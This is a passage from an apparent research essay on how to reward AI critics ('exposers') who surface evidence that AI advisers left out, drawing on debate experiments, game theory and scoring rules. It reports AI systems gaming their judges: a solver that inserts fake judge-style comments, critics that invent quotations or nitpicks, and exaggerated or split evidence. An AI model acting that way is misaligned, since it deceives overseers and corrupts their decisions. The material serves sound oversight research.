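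Only the Shapley values add up to the joint value in both rows. A scheme that penalised advisers for each omission by the removal rule would give them a reason to hide the copy along with the original, since neither omission would then count as material. Courts avoid this by weighing suppressed evidence collectively, as *Kyles* requires.

Economists call signals like the first pair *complements* and signals like the second *substitutes*. In *When are signals complements or substitutes?*, Börgers, Hernando-Veciana and Krähmer (2013) define the terms strictly: two signals are complements if, in every decision problem, each becomes more valuable when the other is available, and substitutes if each always becomes less valuable. They show how to test whether signals meet this definition by comparing two specially constructed signals in Blackwell's ordering.

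This overseer needs both weak logs to reject, but another overseer might not. If the probability of a fault had started at 0.13, either log alone would have raised it to 0.18, enough for a rejection, and the other would not have affected the decision. So the same two logs are complements at a starting probability of 0.10 and substitutes at 0.13. *Informational Substitutes* (2017) defines these terms for a specific decision rather than for all decisions, which is more useful here. A scheme can't label pairs of logs in advance and has to replay them together on the actual record.

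It also matters whether the crashes are independent. If both have the same cause, the second log may add almost nothing to the first. The pair's ratio would then stay close to 1.5, and there would be no joint value to divide.

The Shapley value takes a lot of computation when there are many items, because it requires the value of every combination. *Quantifying Retriever-Generator Alignment in RAG with Local Explanations* (2026) notes that exact calculation is feasible only for small numbers of documents. *MaxShapley* (2025) divides credit among the sources of an AI-written search answer by breaking the answer into key points, scoring how well each source supports each point, and counting only the best support for a point. This makes exact Shapley values easy to compute, and it works well for sources that repeat each other or cover different points. But two weak logs about the same fault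 would never count for more than the stronger of them, so the method would miss the case in the first row of the table.

### Splitting one item into many

When credit depends on the number of items, an exposer can gain by choosing how to count them. If each item earns credit for the effect it would have alone, the exposer can submit the log with a ratio of 4 twice and collect 8.46 each time.

Under the removal rule, an exposer can instead increase the reward by splitting one piece of evidence into parts. A single log with a ratio of 2.25 earns 2. Splitting it into two independent parts with ratios of 1.5 earns 4, and splitting it into three equal parts earns 6, because the overseer would still approve if any one part were missing, so each part earns the full 2. With four equal parts the reward is zero, since any three are enough for a rejection. An exposer who knows the switching point can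 work out how many parts earn the largest reward.

Under the Shapley value, a lone exposer gains nothing from splitting, because the credits always add up to the joint value. When several exposers share that value, one can gain at the others' expense by submitting duplicates. In an example from *A Marketplace for Data* (2018), two sellers offer identical data and each receives half the payment. If one submits her data twice, her share rises to two thirds. With two exposers and the log worth 8.46, the one who duplicates it would get 5.64 and the other 2.82.

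Han, Wooldridge and colleagues (2020), in *Replication Robust Payoff Allocation in Submodular Cooperative Games*, prove that this weakness exists in any setting with diminishing returns, where copying an item once never reduces its owner's total Shapley credit and often increases it. They compare this with the *Banzhaf value*, which averages an item's contribution over all combinations of the other items, equally weighted. One extra copy leaves the owner's Banzhaf total unchanged, and further copies reduce it.

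That removes the gain from copying but not the harm to others. In the example with two exposers, each starts with a Banzhaf credit of 4.23. After one of them duplicates the log, the copier still has 4.23 but the other drops to 2.12, so an exposer can hurt a competitor without losing any credit. The credits also no longer add up to 8.46.

If exposers are paid for each disclosure as it arrives, two who each hold one of the weak logs would both rather wait, because the first to disclose gets nothing and the second gets 2. *Informational Substitutes* proves a similar result for prediction markets, in which traders profit by moving a forecast closer to the truth. Traders hold back their information as long as possible when it is strongly complementary, and rush to reveal it when it is strongly substitutable.

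A scheme with only two advisers can avoid most of this, because only one rival can expose each adviser's omissions. The scheme can test everything the adviser omitted on the same point in a single replay and credit the exposer once for the joint effect. The exposer then earns 2 for the two weak logs, however it divides them, and nothing for a copy.

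## What experiments with AI debaters and critics show

A replay measures how a judge reacts to a log that someone has already found and described neutrally. For a reward scheme to work, a rival must first find the log, and the judge must then weigh it correctly while the rival argues about it. Researchers have tested both steps, usually together, by having people or AI systems argue in front of a judge who knows less than they do.

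Most of these experiments reward debaters for persuading the judge, or don't reward them at all, and then measure whether the judge picked the correct answer. No published experiment seems to reward a critic according to how much the missing evidence mattered, so the results are only indirect evidence about materiality standards.

### Judges who see only quotations

In *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (Michael, Mahdi and colleagues, 2023), pairs of people, many of them university debaters, read a science-fiction story of about 28,000 characters and argued for opposite answers to a question about it. The judge saw only the passages they quoted. In each round a debater could write 750 characters, including up to 250 of verified quotation, so the two together could quote at most about 1.8% of the story per round. For comparison, the researchers ran *consultancies*, in which the judge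 questioned a single expert who argued for the wrong answer half the time.

Judges were right in 84% of the debates and 74% of the consultancies. Debates also averaged 2.7 rounds, compared with 4 for consultancies, and revealed less of the story.

The researchers then labelled one or more causes for each wrong verdict. In 52% of the wrongly judged consultancies, the judge had failed to get key evidence out of a dishonest expert, and in another 20% an honest expert hadn't presented it when it was needed. In 46% of the wrongly judged debates, the honest debater had failed to use important evidence. Since wrong verdicts were also rarer in debates, missing evidence contributed to an error in about 19% of all consultancies but only 7% of all debates. These figures come from roughly 25 wrong verdicts of each kind. Adding a rival seems to have removed more than half of the errors involving missing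 evidence. But both debaters could read the whole story, and an exposer searching thousands of files would presumably miss more.

The judge was sometimes at fault too. In 38% of the wrongly judged debates, the judge missed a clear argument from the honest debater. In 25%, the judge stopped after one round, before either side could answer the other. If the reward for exposing omitted evidence depended on the verdict, some of these debaters would have received nothing for producing the right evidence.

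Each debater's score was the base-2 logarithm of the judge's final probability for that debater's answer. A debater who raised that probability from 0.50 to 0.75 therefore gained 0.58 points, whether the evidence supported 0.75 or only 0.55. Like other rewards for changing someone's belief, this score gives debaters a reason to exaggerate how relevant evidence is.

When GPT-4 replaced the human debaters, judges were right 78% of the time in debates and 80% in consultancies, a difference that could easily be due to chance. An opposing debater is little help to a judge if it can't pick out the evidence. In debates, GPT-4 quoted about a third as much new text per round as the human debaters had, and 35% of what it quoted was repetition.

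Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024), in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, got better results from AI debaters on the same kind of question. A program marked the quotations that matched the story, and the researchers told judges to trust only those. AI judges were 76% accurate with debate and 54% with consultancy, and human judges were 88% and 78% accurate. The researchers also made the debaters more persuasive, for example by generating up to 16 versions of each argument and keeping the one another model preferred. AI judges then became more accurate in debates and less accurate in consultancies. This result is encouraging for a scheme that rewards exposers for being persuasive, provided the other side can answer.

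Even so, Khan and colleagues read the debates that human judges had got wrong and found that the most common cause was a weak argument for the right answer, usually because the debater had chosen poor quotations. They also warn that without verified quotations, a dishonest debater could make up a different story. But verification did not stop debaters from exaggerating the importance of their quotations.

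### Evidence without arguments

Removing language is one way to separate choosing evidence from exaggerating it. In an experiment from Irving and colleagues' original debate proposal, two players revealed small parts of a picture to a judge who had to identify it. In a later version, the judge sees 4 of the picture's 36 squares. One player commits to an answer and reveals squares that support it, and an opponent reveals squares that undermine it.

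When the judge had been trained on random squares, a player without an opponent committed to wrong answers more often the harder it searched for squares that would persuade the judge. Its accuracy fell by 3 to 23 percentage points, depending on the set of pictures. When an opponent chose half the squares, accuracy stayed within about 4 points of its starting level. But having an opponent no longer helped once the judge had been trained on squares that the players selected. This fits Milgrom and Roberts's argument that a sophisticated listener may not need competition.

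Some scoring rules also removed the reason to reveal anything useful. In one variant, the players competed for the higher score but could commit to the same answer. They often did, which guaranteed a tie, so neither gained by showing an informative square. On handwritten digits, a judge who couldn't see the players' answers was right only 58% of the time, slightly less often than with random squares. Similarly, if an exposer earned a reward only for beating its rival and both advisers recommended approval, it would have no reason to produce a log showing that both were wrong.

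### Critics that find more and invent more

These results don't show how many of the accusations were false, but *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues, 2024) examined this. Contractors for OpenAI put subtle bugs into code that ChatGPT had written, so the researchers knew at least some of the bugs a good critic should find. A model called CriticGPT then commented on the code. Contractors rated whether each critique caught the inserted bug, whether it left out any severe problem, and whether it contained invented bugs or nitpicks.

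CriticGPT caught substantially more of the inserted bugs than contractors who reviewed the code without its help. Longer critiques tended to catch more bugs, but they were also more likely to contain invented problems and nitpicks. McAleese and colleagues could adjust this trade-off by generating several critiques of each piece of code and choosing the one with the highest total of a quality score and a bonus for each passage it criticised. A larger bonus favoured longer critiques. A fixed reward for each exposed omission would work much like that bonus.

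The quality score came from a model trained to predict the overall ratings of contractors, who were told to favour accurate, comprehensive and concise critiques without nitpicks. This is the closest of these experiments' rewards to a materiality standard, although it depends on a rater's impression rather than on any decision. Raters also agreed with one another more when they could compare the critique with a description of a known bug. An independent record of what similar logs had meant in the past would probably help someone grading an exposer's claim in the same way.

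The researchers group invented bugs and nitpicks as a single feature of a critique. A materiality scheme would need to count them separately, because fact-checking catches only the invented bugs.

When contractors could delete, edit or add to CriticGPT's comments, they filtered out some of the bad ones. Their critiques caught about as many bugs as CriticGPT's alone and included fewer invented bugs. An overseer could have people filter an exposer's claims in a similar way before reading them, though contractors writing critiques spent a median of about 50 minutes on each example.

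### Training a critic to win

The critic in that experiment learned from ratings of its work. Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) at Google DeepMind found in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* that a critic behaves differently when it learns from the judge's verdict. RLAIF, or reinforcement learning from AI feedback, uses one AI model's verdicts as the reward for training another.

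A single model learned both to solve difficult mathematics problems and to criticise the solutions. A weaker model judged each solution eight times. The solver's reward was the share of votes in favour of its answer, and the critic's reward was the remaining share. Without a critic, the solver learned to trick the judge, for instance by inserting comments written to look like the judge's own. Its reward kept rising while its accuracy fell. With a critic, accuracy peaked at 74.7% instead of 72.6% and then declined much less. Training on the known answers gave 77.3%, so adding the critic closed nearly half of the gap.

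During training, the critic also went from often conceding that a solution was correct to rarely doing so. Many of its criticisms correctly identified steps that the solver had skipped. Others were quibbles about wording, such as whether the numbers in a problem should be real or complex. These quibbles seldom won a majority, but a critic that changed one vote in eight still earned an eighth of the full reward.

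Kenton and colleagues tried two sets of instructions for the critic. One told it to confirm correct solutions and criticise only material flaws, and the other told it to make the strongest case against every solution. After training, the critic behaved the same under both. The first set amounted to a materiality standard, but the reward did not depend on following it, and the critic learned to ignore it. Telling an exposer to report only important omissions will probably achieve little if the exposer is still rewarded for reporting unimportant ones.

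The criticisms got worse when the researchers made the judge less capable by stopping it from reasoning at length and limiting its responses to fewer than fifty words. The critic routinely made up quotations or falsely accused the solver of misreading the problem, and the judge was easily swayed. Letting the solver reply nearly restored the accuracy that the ordinary judge had achieved without a reply from the solver. The solver's replies also became more aggressive, with text in capitals and accusations against the critic.

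In early trials without a word limit, the critic also wrote longer and longer criticisms and won on almost every problem. Limits of up to 150 words prevented this but sometimes left too little room to explain a subtle error. Kenton and colleagues think a critic will probably learn to exploit the judge unless the rules restrict it. They also describe a similar experiment by Wells and colleagues in which the solver became more accurate while the critic exploited the judge with spurious criticisms. The description of the critic's habits is qualitative, so it doesn't establish what proportion of its criticisms were false or trivial.

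A separate test rewarded the critic for bringing the judge to the correct verdict, whether that meant defending a solution or attacking it. This didn't work much better, and the critic improved only slowly. Yet when the researchers trained the critic to judge solutions itself, it learned to do so accurately. The difficulty seems to have been in convincing the judge, which the researchers suspect was too noisy or too hard to sway. An exposer whose reward depends on such a judge may receive no reward even if it describes an important log correctly.

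### Checking the criticism or taking the critic's word

*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) tests how a judge weighs a criticism. A stronger model proposed an answer to a programming problem or a visual logic puzzle, a critic chose whether to agree, and a weaker judge then decided whether the answer was correct. The judge had the whole problem and answer from the start, so the experiment does not test whether a rival uncovers hidden evidence.

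The researchers measured the judge's performance with macro-F1, which weights recognising right answers and recognising wrong ones equally, so a judge can't score well by approving everything. They also reviewed correct verdicts to see how often the judge had worked through the problem itself. They compared the results with consultancy, in which the proposer defends its own answer and nobody criticises it. The ranges in the table cover versions with and without further rounds of argument.

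| Proposer and judge | Gain in macro-F1 from debate (points) | Judge checked for itself, no critic | Judge checked for itself, with critic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-122B and Qwen3.5-35B | 7.3 to 14.0, depending on instructions | 94–99% | 97–98% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash | 14.0 | 78–88% | 91–100% |
| Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.5 | 15.7 | 98–100% | 100% |
| gpt-oss-120B and gpt-oss-20B | 1.4 (not significant) | 67–82% | 16–31% |
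| Qwen3.5-35B and Qwen3-4B | −0.2 (not significant) | 61–67% | 25–53% |

In the first three rows, the judge kept checking the answer after a critic was added, and the critic was better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones. In the last two, the critic was no better than the judge, and adding it made the judge much less likely to check the answer. The judge instead treated the criticism as testimony and summarised it. With only five pairs, Elasky and colleagues can't tell whether the judge's checking or the critic's advantage matters more, or whether both simply reflect more capable models.

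Before rewarding anyone, a scheme's designers could test whether its judge stops checking when an exposer appears. If it does, its verdict on materiality partly reflects the exposer's opinion, and replaying the case in neutral words would be especially useful.

The critics' mistakes were mostly approvals of wrong answers, not invented faults. This is almost the reverse of what happened at DeepMind, and the obvious explanation is the reward, since Elasky and colleagues didn't train their critics to win and let them agree with the proposer. The models and tasks also differed, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the reward, but it suggests that critics invent and inflate faults at least partly because of how they are rewarded.

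Nearly all the benefit came from the critic's first message. In the pairs where debate helped, judges who saw only the opening statements agreed with judges of the full debate on 94% to 99% of verdicts. This seems to conflict with the DeepMind experiment, where the solver's reply was valuable. A reply probably matters more when the critic has learned to bluff and the judge is too weak to notice. A scheme that rewards exposers should therefore keep the accused adviser's right to reply, even though it looks unnecessary with untrained critics.

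### Judges who already have an opinion

Judges may also discount good evidence that conflicts with their existing beliefs. In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025) recruited 68 people, half with mainstream views about COVID-19 and half with sceptical ones. Participants judged factual claims about the disease before and after talking to either two opposed AI debaters or a single AI consultant. Their accuracy rose from 63.2% to 70.1% with debate and fell from 61.4% to 60.0% with consultancy.

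Most of debate's advantage came from protecting judges who were already right. Among judges with mainstream views who started with the correct answer, about 13% abandoned it after a debate, compared with 36% after a consultancy. Judges with sceptical views improved under both methods, with no statistically significant difference between the two. A rival adviser can therefore be valuable by stopping the other adviser from changing the judge's decision for the worse. An outcome-change test would give that rival no credit if it compared the final decision only with the judge's starting position. It has to compare the final decision with what the judge would have decided after hearing the other adviser alone.

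The researchers also classified the debaters' methods of persuasion. The most common was citing conflicting evidence, which appeared in about two thirds of debates. But the classification doesn't separate important conflicting evidence from trivial or misdescribed evidence, so it can't show how often debaters exaggerated the relevance of the evidence they cited.

Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, compared human and AI judges on scientific and technological topics that few people know well. They designed the human experiments so that about half of the judges began with a mistaken general belief. Two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 debated in turns of at most 100 words. Human accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6% after debate but did not improve with a single consultant. The 507 human judgments came from five experiments,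 so each comparison involves far fewer people.

AI judges gave mixed results. When the researchers didn't assign them a prior belief, GPT-5.2's accuracy rose from 84.8% to 90.4%, while Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 85.3% to 78.9%, a drop that narrowly missed statistical significance. Both remained far more accurate than the human judges and had much less room to improve. If materiality were measured by how far the judge's view moved, the same debates would appear to contain plenty of material evidence with human judges and little with GPT-5.2.

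Carro and colleagues also let groups of judges discuss their verdicts. In groups of similar AI judges, minorities with the right answer adopted the majority's answer more often than minorities with the wrong answer did. In diverse groups, the pattern reversed. So if several copies of one model have to decide whether an omitted log mattered, it is probably safer to collect their votes separately than to let them discuss the case.

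### An experiment that pays by materiality

A direct test of the standards needs evidence whose importance the researchers know. They could take software changes already known to be faulty or safe and add artificial log messages to each kind at set rates. Those rates would determine each message's likelihood ratio, so a message added equally often to both kinds would not help identify faulty changes, however alarming it sounded.

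The researchers would choose which logs the adviser for approval leaves out. In some cases all the omissions would be trivial, and a good exposer should say nothing. Others would contain two logs that matter only together, or a damaging log with an innocent explanation in another file. The probability of a fault before the exposure should also vary, from 0.01 through 0.10 to 0.16, because the outcome-change test and the importance standard disagree most at the lowest and highest values.

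Researchers would then train copies of the same exposer under different rewards:

- the judge's votes, as in the DeepMind experiment
- the change in the judge's belief
- a changed decision in a replay
- a panel's opinion that a reasonable overseer would have considered the log important
- the value of the disclosed item, calculated once from the true likelihood ratio and once from the exposer's own figure.

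Each rule should give the same average reward to an exposer that reports every log accurately, since otherwise the size of the reward could explain the results. Training would have to run long enough for bad habits to appear, because DeepMind's critic was still conceding early in training.

Researchers should first measure the proportion of material omissions that the exposer finds. They should then compare the judge's probability of a fault with the correct one, to test whether the judge gives the log the right weight. They should also count false claims and trivial claims separately, compare each claimed ratio with the true one, and calculate the overseer's average payoff after deducting the effort of reading the claims. Running every condition with a strong and a weak judge, and with and without a reply from the accused adviser, would show how much protection a strong judge and a reply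 provide.

The test is feasible. Detecting a fall in the share of trivial claims from 30% to 20% would take about 290 independent claims per rule, assuming the same error rates as in the replay example. Repeating the training several times under each rule would take more resources, but it is needed because two runs with the same reward can produce different exposers.

If all the rules produced similar numbers of trivial claims, the choice of standard would matter less than the quality of the judge. If exposers inflated the ratio only when the reward used their own figure, the value standard would be sound, and the scheme would mainly need an independent source for the ratio.

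## Fixed, threshold and proportional rewards

A scheme that has established how much an omission mattered still has to decide what to pay the exposer. The rule that turns the finding into a payment is the *reward schedule*. Let $n$ be the number of omitted files that the exposer produces, and $v$ the value of the disclosed evidence to the decision, calculated as before from the old and new probabilities of a fault. The three basic schedules are

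$$\text{fixed: } b\,n \qquad\quad \text{threshold: } T \text{ if } v > \tau, \text{ otherwise } 0 \qquad\quad \text{proportional: } k\,v.$$

The cut-off $\tau$ is zero below, so the threshold schedule pays whenever the evidence should have changed the decision. Setting $b = 1$, $T = 2$ and $k = 0.38$ makes the comparison fair, because every schedule then pays a total of 4 to an exposer who honestly presents a decisive crash log (likelihood ratio 4) in one case, a weak log (1.5) in another and a pair of weak logs in a third.

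| Exposure | Effect on the overseer's average payoff | Fixed | Threshold | Proportional |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Decisive log | +8.46 | 1 | 2 | 3.24 |
| Weak log, described correctly | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Weak log presented as decisive; scheme reads the ratio from the overseer's belief | −1.43 | 1 | 2 | 3.24 |
| Weak log presented as decisive; scheme uses an independent ratio | −1.43 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
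| Two weak logs that matter only together | +2 | 2 | 2 | 0.76 |

### What exposers would learn to do

An exposer on a fixed reward gains nothing by exaggerating, because it earns 1 for the weak log whatever it claims, but it does gain by finding more logs. If finding a trivial log takes effort worth 0.2 and finding a decisive one takes effort worth 1.5, the exposer nets 0.8 from each trivial log and loses 0.5 on each decisive one, so it will search only for trivial logs. A fixed reward makes more sense for a closed list, such as the failed tests that every adviser must hand over, because nobody can expose more missing tests than the list contains.

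The threshold schedule makes decisive logs profitable and weak ones worthless, but the reward jumps abruptly at the threshold. For an overseer who starts at a fault probability of 0.10, the threshold is a ratio of 1.8. An exposer with a log of ratio 1.7 earns 2 by convincing someone that the ratio is 1.9, so it will spend its effort on persuasion. Once one crash has changed the decision, the exposer has no reason to look for a second, even if the second would show the overseer how serious the problem is. Basing the reward on the change in the judge's approval rate would make the jump less abrupt. If a replay with neutral wording shows approvals falling from 90% to 80%, the exposer would get a tenth of the full reward.

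Proportional pay encourages exposers to search for the evidence that matters most. It also weakens the temptation to inflate a ratio near the threshold, because pushing it from 1.7 to 1.9 earns only 0.18. But as with any value measure that relies on the exposer's figure or the overseer's belief, exaggeration can raise the payment. Passing off a ratio of 4 as 20 raises it from 3.24 to 12, while the threshold schedule pays 2 in either case.

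The exposer's share of the evidence's value, $k$, affects how hard it searches. An exposer who receives 38% of the value will search only when the evidence it expects to find is worth more than 2.6 times the effort. With $k = 1$ it would search exactly as much as the overseer should want, but a human exposer would then keep the whole gain. For an AI system in training the reward is only a number, so designers can set $k$ at 1 and subtract the system's computing time, measured in the same units.

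### Paying for a changed mind

Evan Hubinger's 2020 proposal, *AI safety via market making*, comes close to rewarding a model for moving the overseer's belief. One model predicts what a human will think about a question at the end of the procedure. A second model, the adversary, looks for a message that will move the human's view as far as possible from that prediction. They repeat this until the prediction stops changing. Hubinger hoped that the prediction would then match what the human would think after seeing all the relevant information.

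If the overseer and the predictor both start at 0.10, an adversary who presents the weak log as decisive moves the overseer's estimate nearly five times as far as one who describes it correctly.

Repetition gives some protection, because once the overseer is at 0.31, the adversary can earn more by revealing the correct ratio, which brings the overseer back to 0.14. A predictor that has learned to expect the correction will forecast 0.14 from the start, and people can rely on its forecast without trusting any single message. But this assumes that the overseer finds the correction at least as convincing as the exaggeration. A reward scheme that copied only the adversary's half of the design would reward an exposer both for misleading the overseer and for then correcting the error.

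*From Competition to Coordination* (2025) applies market making to groups of language models, and presents it as replacing a contest of persuasion with an equilibrium of incentives. It also points out that the agents can be blind to past information, which should prevent long-term scheming. An exposer could still inflate the importance of a crash log, because that takes only one message.

### Paying for being right

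The obvious repair is to wait until it is known whether the software was faulty, then pay the exposer a share $k$ of the realised gain. With $k = 0.38$, an exposer whose log led to a rejection gets 19.1 if the software was faulty and loses 3.8 if it was safe. The average payoff is still 3.24 for the decisive log, but it is −0.55 for the inflated weak log, so an exposer who exaggerates now loses on average.

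Another way to use the truth is to pay for better forecasts. Robin Hanson, an economist, proposed *market scoring rules* in the early 2000s. Participants take turns changing a shared forecast, and each earns the score of the new forecast minus the score of the old one. With the logarithmic version, an exposer who changes the forecast from $r_{\text{old}}$ to $r_{\text{new}}$ earns

$$\ln \frac{r_{\text{new}}(\omega)}{r_{\text{old}}(\omega)},$$

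where $r(\omega)$ is the probability that the forecast gave to the state $\omega$ that turned out to be true. The human debaters who argued about science-fiction stories also had a logarithmic score, but theirs rose with the judge's confidence in whichever answer they were defending. Hanson's rule pays for confidence in the true answer, even if it helps the other side.

The payments in a sequence also add up to the improvement from the first forecast to the last. An exposer who submits one log in three pieces therefore earns no more in total than one who submits it whole, and submitting a copy earns nothing. The scheme never pays more than $\ln 10$, or about 2.3, on one decision when the starting probability is 0.10.

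The two repairs punish different exaggerations. The table assumes that the overseer believes the exposer and acts accordingly.

| Log and claim | Average change in log score | Average realised gain |
|---|---|---|
| Ratio 1.5, claimed as 1.5 | 0.009 | 0 |
| Ratio 1.5, claimed as just over 1.8 | 0.007 | −1.43 |
| Ratio 1.5, claimed as 4 | −0.064 | −1.43 |
| Ratio 4, claimed as 4 | 0.164 | 8.46 |
| Ratio 4, claimed as 20 | −0.143 | 8.46 |

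Realised gain doesn't penalise an exposer for turning a ratio of 4 into 20, because the overseer should reject the software at either ratio. The log score does, but an exposer who moves the weak log just past the switching point loses only 0.002 of its average score, while the overseer loses 1.43.

This weakness of the log score matters a lot if the exposer also wants the overseer to reject. If a rejection is worth 1 to the exposer, the scheme would have to multiply the score by about 470 to make the nudge unprofitable. If the scheme rewards realised gain instead, giving the exposer a share of just over 0.7 is enough. A sensible scheme could base most of the reward on realised gain and add a small forecast score to encourage the exposer to report ratios honestly.

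Both methods require an exposer who can lose. If the scheme never collected the negative payments, the inflated weak log would bring in 19.1 for every faulty change it happened to stop, and cost nothing otherwise. (How to collect them, through deposits or penalties, is a question of its own.)

### When nobody releases the software

An overseer who rejects a change may never learn whether it was faulty. A scheme that scores only the cases where the overseer approved therefore gives exposers an incentive to understate the risk. An exposer that describes the decisive log correctly causes a rejection and receives nothing. If it claims a fault probability of only 0.16, the overseer approves a change worth −8.46 and learns whether it was faulty, and the exposer earns an average of 0.097 for improving the forecast.

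This problem also arises in *decision markets*, where forecasts determine which action someone takes. Yiling Chen and colleagues gave a solution in *Decision Markets with Good Incentives* (2011). The decision-maker gives every action some chance of being chosen and divides the payment by the probability of the action it took. If the overseer approves a random 5% of the changes it would otherwise reject, the scheme multiplies the scores in those cases by 20 and pays nothing in the rest. The exposer's average payment is then the same as if the truth always came out, so it has no reason to distort its claims to influence which cases get scored.

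The drawback is that the overseer has to release software it thinks is probably dangerous. For changes with a log of ratio 4, approving 5% of them loses an average of 0.42 per case. The payments also become much more erratic. In most cases the exposer gets nothing, in a few it gets 22.5 and in others it loses 5.2. If every outcome were known, an honest exposer's average score on decisive logs would be two standard errors from zero after about 60 cases. Under the 5% rule, this would take about 1,300 cases.

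For software, the overseer has a better option, which is to send a random 5% of rejected changes for thorough inspection in a sealed test environment. This provides the known chance of learning the truth that the formula requires. The selection has to be random, or at least follow known probabilities. If auditors picked the claims that looked dubious and the scheme still multiplied by 20, exposers would learn to make their claims look respectable. The inspection also has to be reliable, because otherwise the exposer will do best by predicting the inspector's mistakes as well as the faults.

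During training, designers can avoid most of this by using old software changes whose history they know. They can then score every case, including those the AI overseer rejects, without releasing anything. But an exposer may behave differently once it advises on new software, so the inspections would still be necessary.

### Paying for the decision itself

*Advocates* (1999), by Mathias Dewatripont and Jean Tirole, gives the best-known economic argument for paying advisers according to the decision reached. The DeepMind critic might suggest that nobody should pay them this way, since it learned to quibble when its reward came from the judge's votes.

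The argument is about the effort of finding evidence. In a simplified version, someone can search for evidence that a change is faulty and for evidence that it is safe. Each search costs 1 and succeeds 40% of the time. If the searches turn up nothing, or turn up evidence on both sides, the overseer sticks to a default, such as a limited trial. Payments can depend only on the overseer's decision.

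If a single neutral investigator is paid when the overseer departs from the default, one search earns the payment 40% of the time. Both searches together earn it only 48% of the time, because the second often cancels out the first. The payment has to be 12.5 to make the second search worthwhile, so the investigator receives an average of 6 for searches that cost 2. If each search succeeded at least half the time, no payment would make the second one worthwhile.

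Using two advocates avoids this problem. The one arguing for rejection searches for faults and is paid if the overseer rejects, which happens 24% of the time, when it finds evidence and its opponent doesn't. A payment of about 4.2 covers its effort. The same is true for the other advocate, so the total payment averages only 2. The overseer gets the same evidence for a third of what it would pay one agent to do both jobs.

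Dewatripont and Tirole recognised that advocacy can also lead to manipulated information. An advocate who finds evidence for the other side has an incentive to conceal it, which exposure rewards are meant to prevent. Their result therefore supports paying advisers partly according to the decision, so that they search for evidence, and paying exposers according to some measure of the truth. If exposers' pay also depends on the decision, they have the same motive to exaggerate evidence that advocates have to conceal it.

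### A small reward for the whole truth

A scheme could instead reward the adviser that would otherwise hide the log. Sergiu Hart, Ilan Kremer and Motty Perry studied this in 2017 for *evidence games*, in which a sender can leave out evidence but can't fabricate it. They gave the sender a tiny advantage for telling the whole truth, so that it discloses everything unless hiding some evidence would get it a better result. According to *Disclosure Games with Large Evidence Spaces*, they found that the listener then does as well as if it had committed in advance to the best way of responding to evidence.

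If a tiny reward were enough, it would cost little and nobody would have to measure materiality. But the proof assumes a listener who can adjust their response by degrees, like an investor choosing how much to put into a fund. *Equilibrium Refinement in Finite Evidence Games* (Jiang, 2020) shows how the argument can fail for a yes-or-no choice.

In his example, an aircraft manufacturer asks the regulator to certify a new design, which is equally likely to be good or bad. Two thirds of the time, a manufacturer with a bad design has evidence of this, such as mechanical failures during test flights. The regulator gains 1 by approving a good design and loses 2 by approving a bad one, so it should approve only if the design is at least two-thirds likely to be good. The manufacturer gains 1 from approval whether the design is good or bad.

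If the regulator rejected every manufacturer that disclosed nothing, hiding evidence would be pointless, and a tiny reward would be enough to bring it out. But if every manufacturer with bad evidence disclosed it, each silent one would have a 75% chance of having a good design, and the regulator ought to approve them. If it approved them, manufacturers would go back to hiding their failures, that chance would fall to 50%, and the regulator ought to reject them.

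In the only stable outcome with the tiny reward, manufacturers hide their evidence a quarter of the time, and the regulator randomly approves a fraction of silent applicants equal to the reward divided by the value of approval. If the reward is 1% of what approval is worth, the regulator approves 1% of them. On average, it is no better off than if it rejected every design.

A reward larger than the value of approval would lead manufacturers to disclose any evidence they had. The regulator could then safely approve those that stayed silent, and would gain an average of 1/6 per design before paying for the rewards. The software overseer also makes a yes-or-no choice, so a bonus for candour may achieve little unless it is comparable to what the adviser gains from approval. Someone also has to check that the disclosure was complete, which requires either access to the adviser's files or a rival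 who can find what is missing.

### Counting evidence instead of weighing it

All these payments depend on how much a log matters, or on finding that out later. Heckett and Conitzer (2025), in *Designing Rules for Choosing a Winner in a Debate*, instead design rules that pick the side with more evidence, without judging the relevance of any particular item.

In their example, a politician wants to know whether increases in the minimum wage have usually gone with higher or lower productivity. Two biased economists know every past case. One has 32 supporting cases and the other has 8, but the politician doesn't know which has more and has time to check only four from each. Both economists can supply four genuine cases, so simply asking each for four doesn't help the politician tell which side has more.

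The politician therefore adds an arbitrary condition unrelated to productivity, such as a preference for countries with seven letters in their names. The economist with 32 cases is much more likely to have four that meet it. There are 35,960 ways to choose four cases from 32 and only 70 ways to choose four from 8, so even a modest advantage in evidence gives an economist far more flexibility in choosing which cases to present.

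In the best rule that Heckett and Conitzer construct, the politician randomly marks about 0.45% of all possible sets of four cases, separately for each economist, and publishes the list. An economist who submits a marked set beats one who doesn't. If both submit marked sets, the winner is the one the politician drew at random in advance for that pair of sets. The economist with 32 cases will have about 162 marked sets to choose from, while the other will usually have one or none, so the first can nearly always find a set that wins. The politician picks the right side more than 99.99% of the time.

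That figure applies when each economist knows what evidence the other has. If they don't, the politician can publish a random ranking of all the sets and declare the higher-ranked submission the winner. The weaker side wins only if the best of its 70 sets outranks all 35,960 of its opponent's, which happens about 0.2% of the time. If the politician could check just one case from each side, the weaker side would win 20% of the time under the same method.

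An exposer gains nothing by exaggerating relevance under a rule that ignores it. Such a rule also removes the need for an exposer in some disputes, because an adviser can't hide a shortage of evidence by choosing its best four items.

A rule that counts items would let 32 trivial crashes beat 8 decisive ones. It suits questions where each item counts about equally and the side with more of them is usually right, but not a dispute over a single crash log. Advisers would also have a reason to split one case into several or to run hundreds of quick tests that favour their side.

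The judge must commit to the rule beforehand and follow it even when the losing side's four examples look more impressive. Heckett and Conitzer also find that extra evidence can make the judge less accurate when the debaters can't see each other's evidence. In one of their games, based on rock-paper-scissors, the judge can always choose correctly if the deserving side holds only the item that beats its rival's. If that side holds all three items, it no longer knows which one to play, and the judge will err at least one time in six.

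### Advisers who plan the omission together

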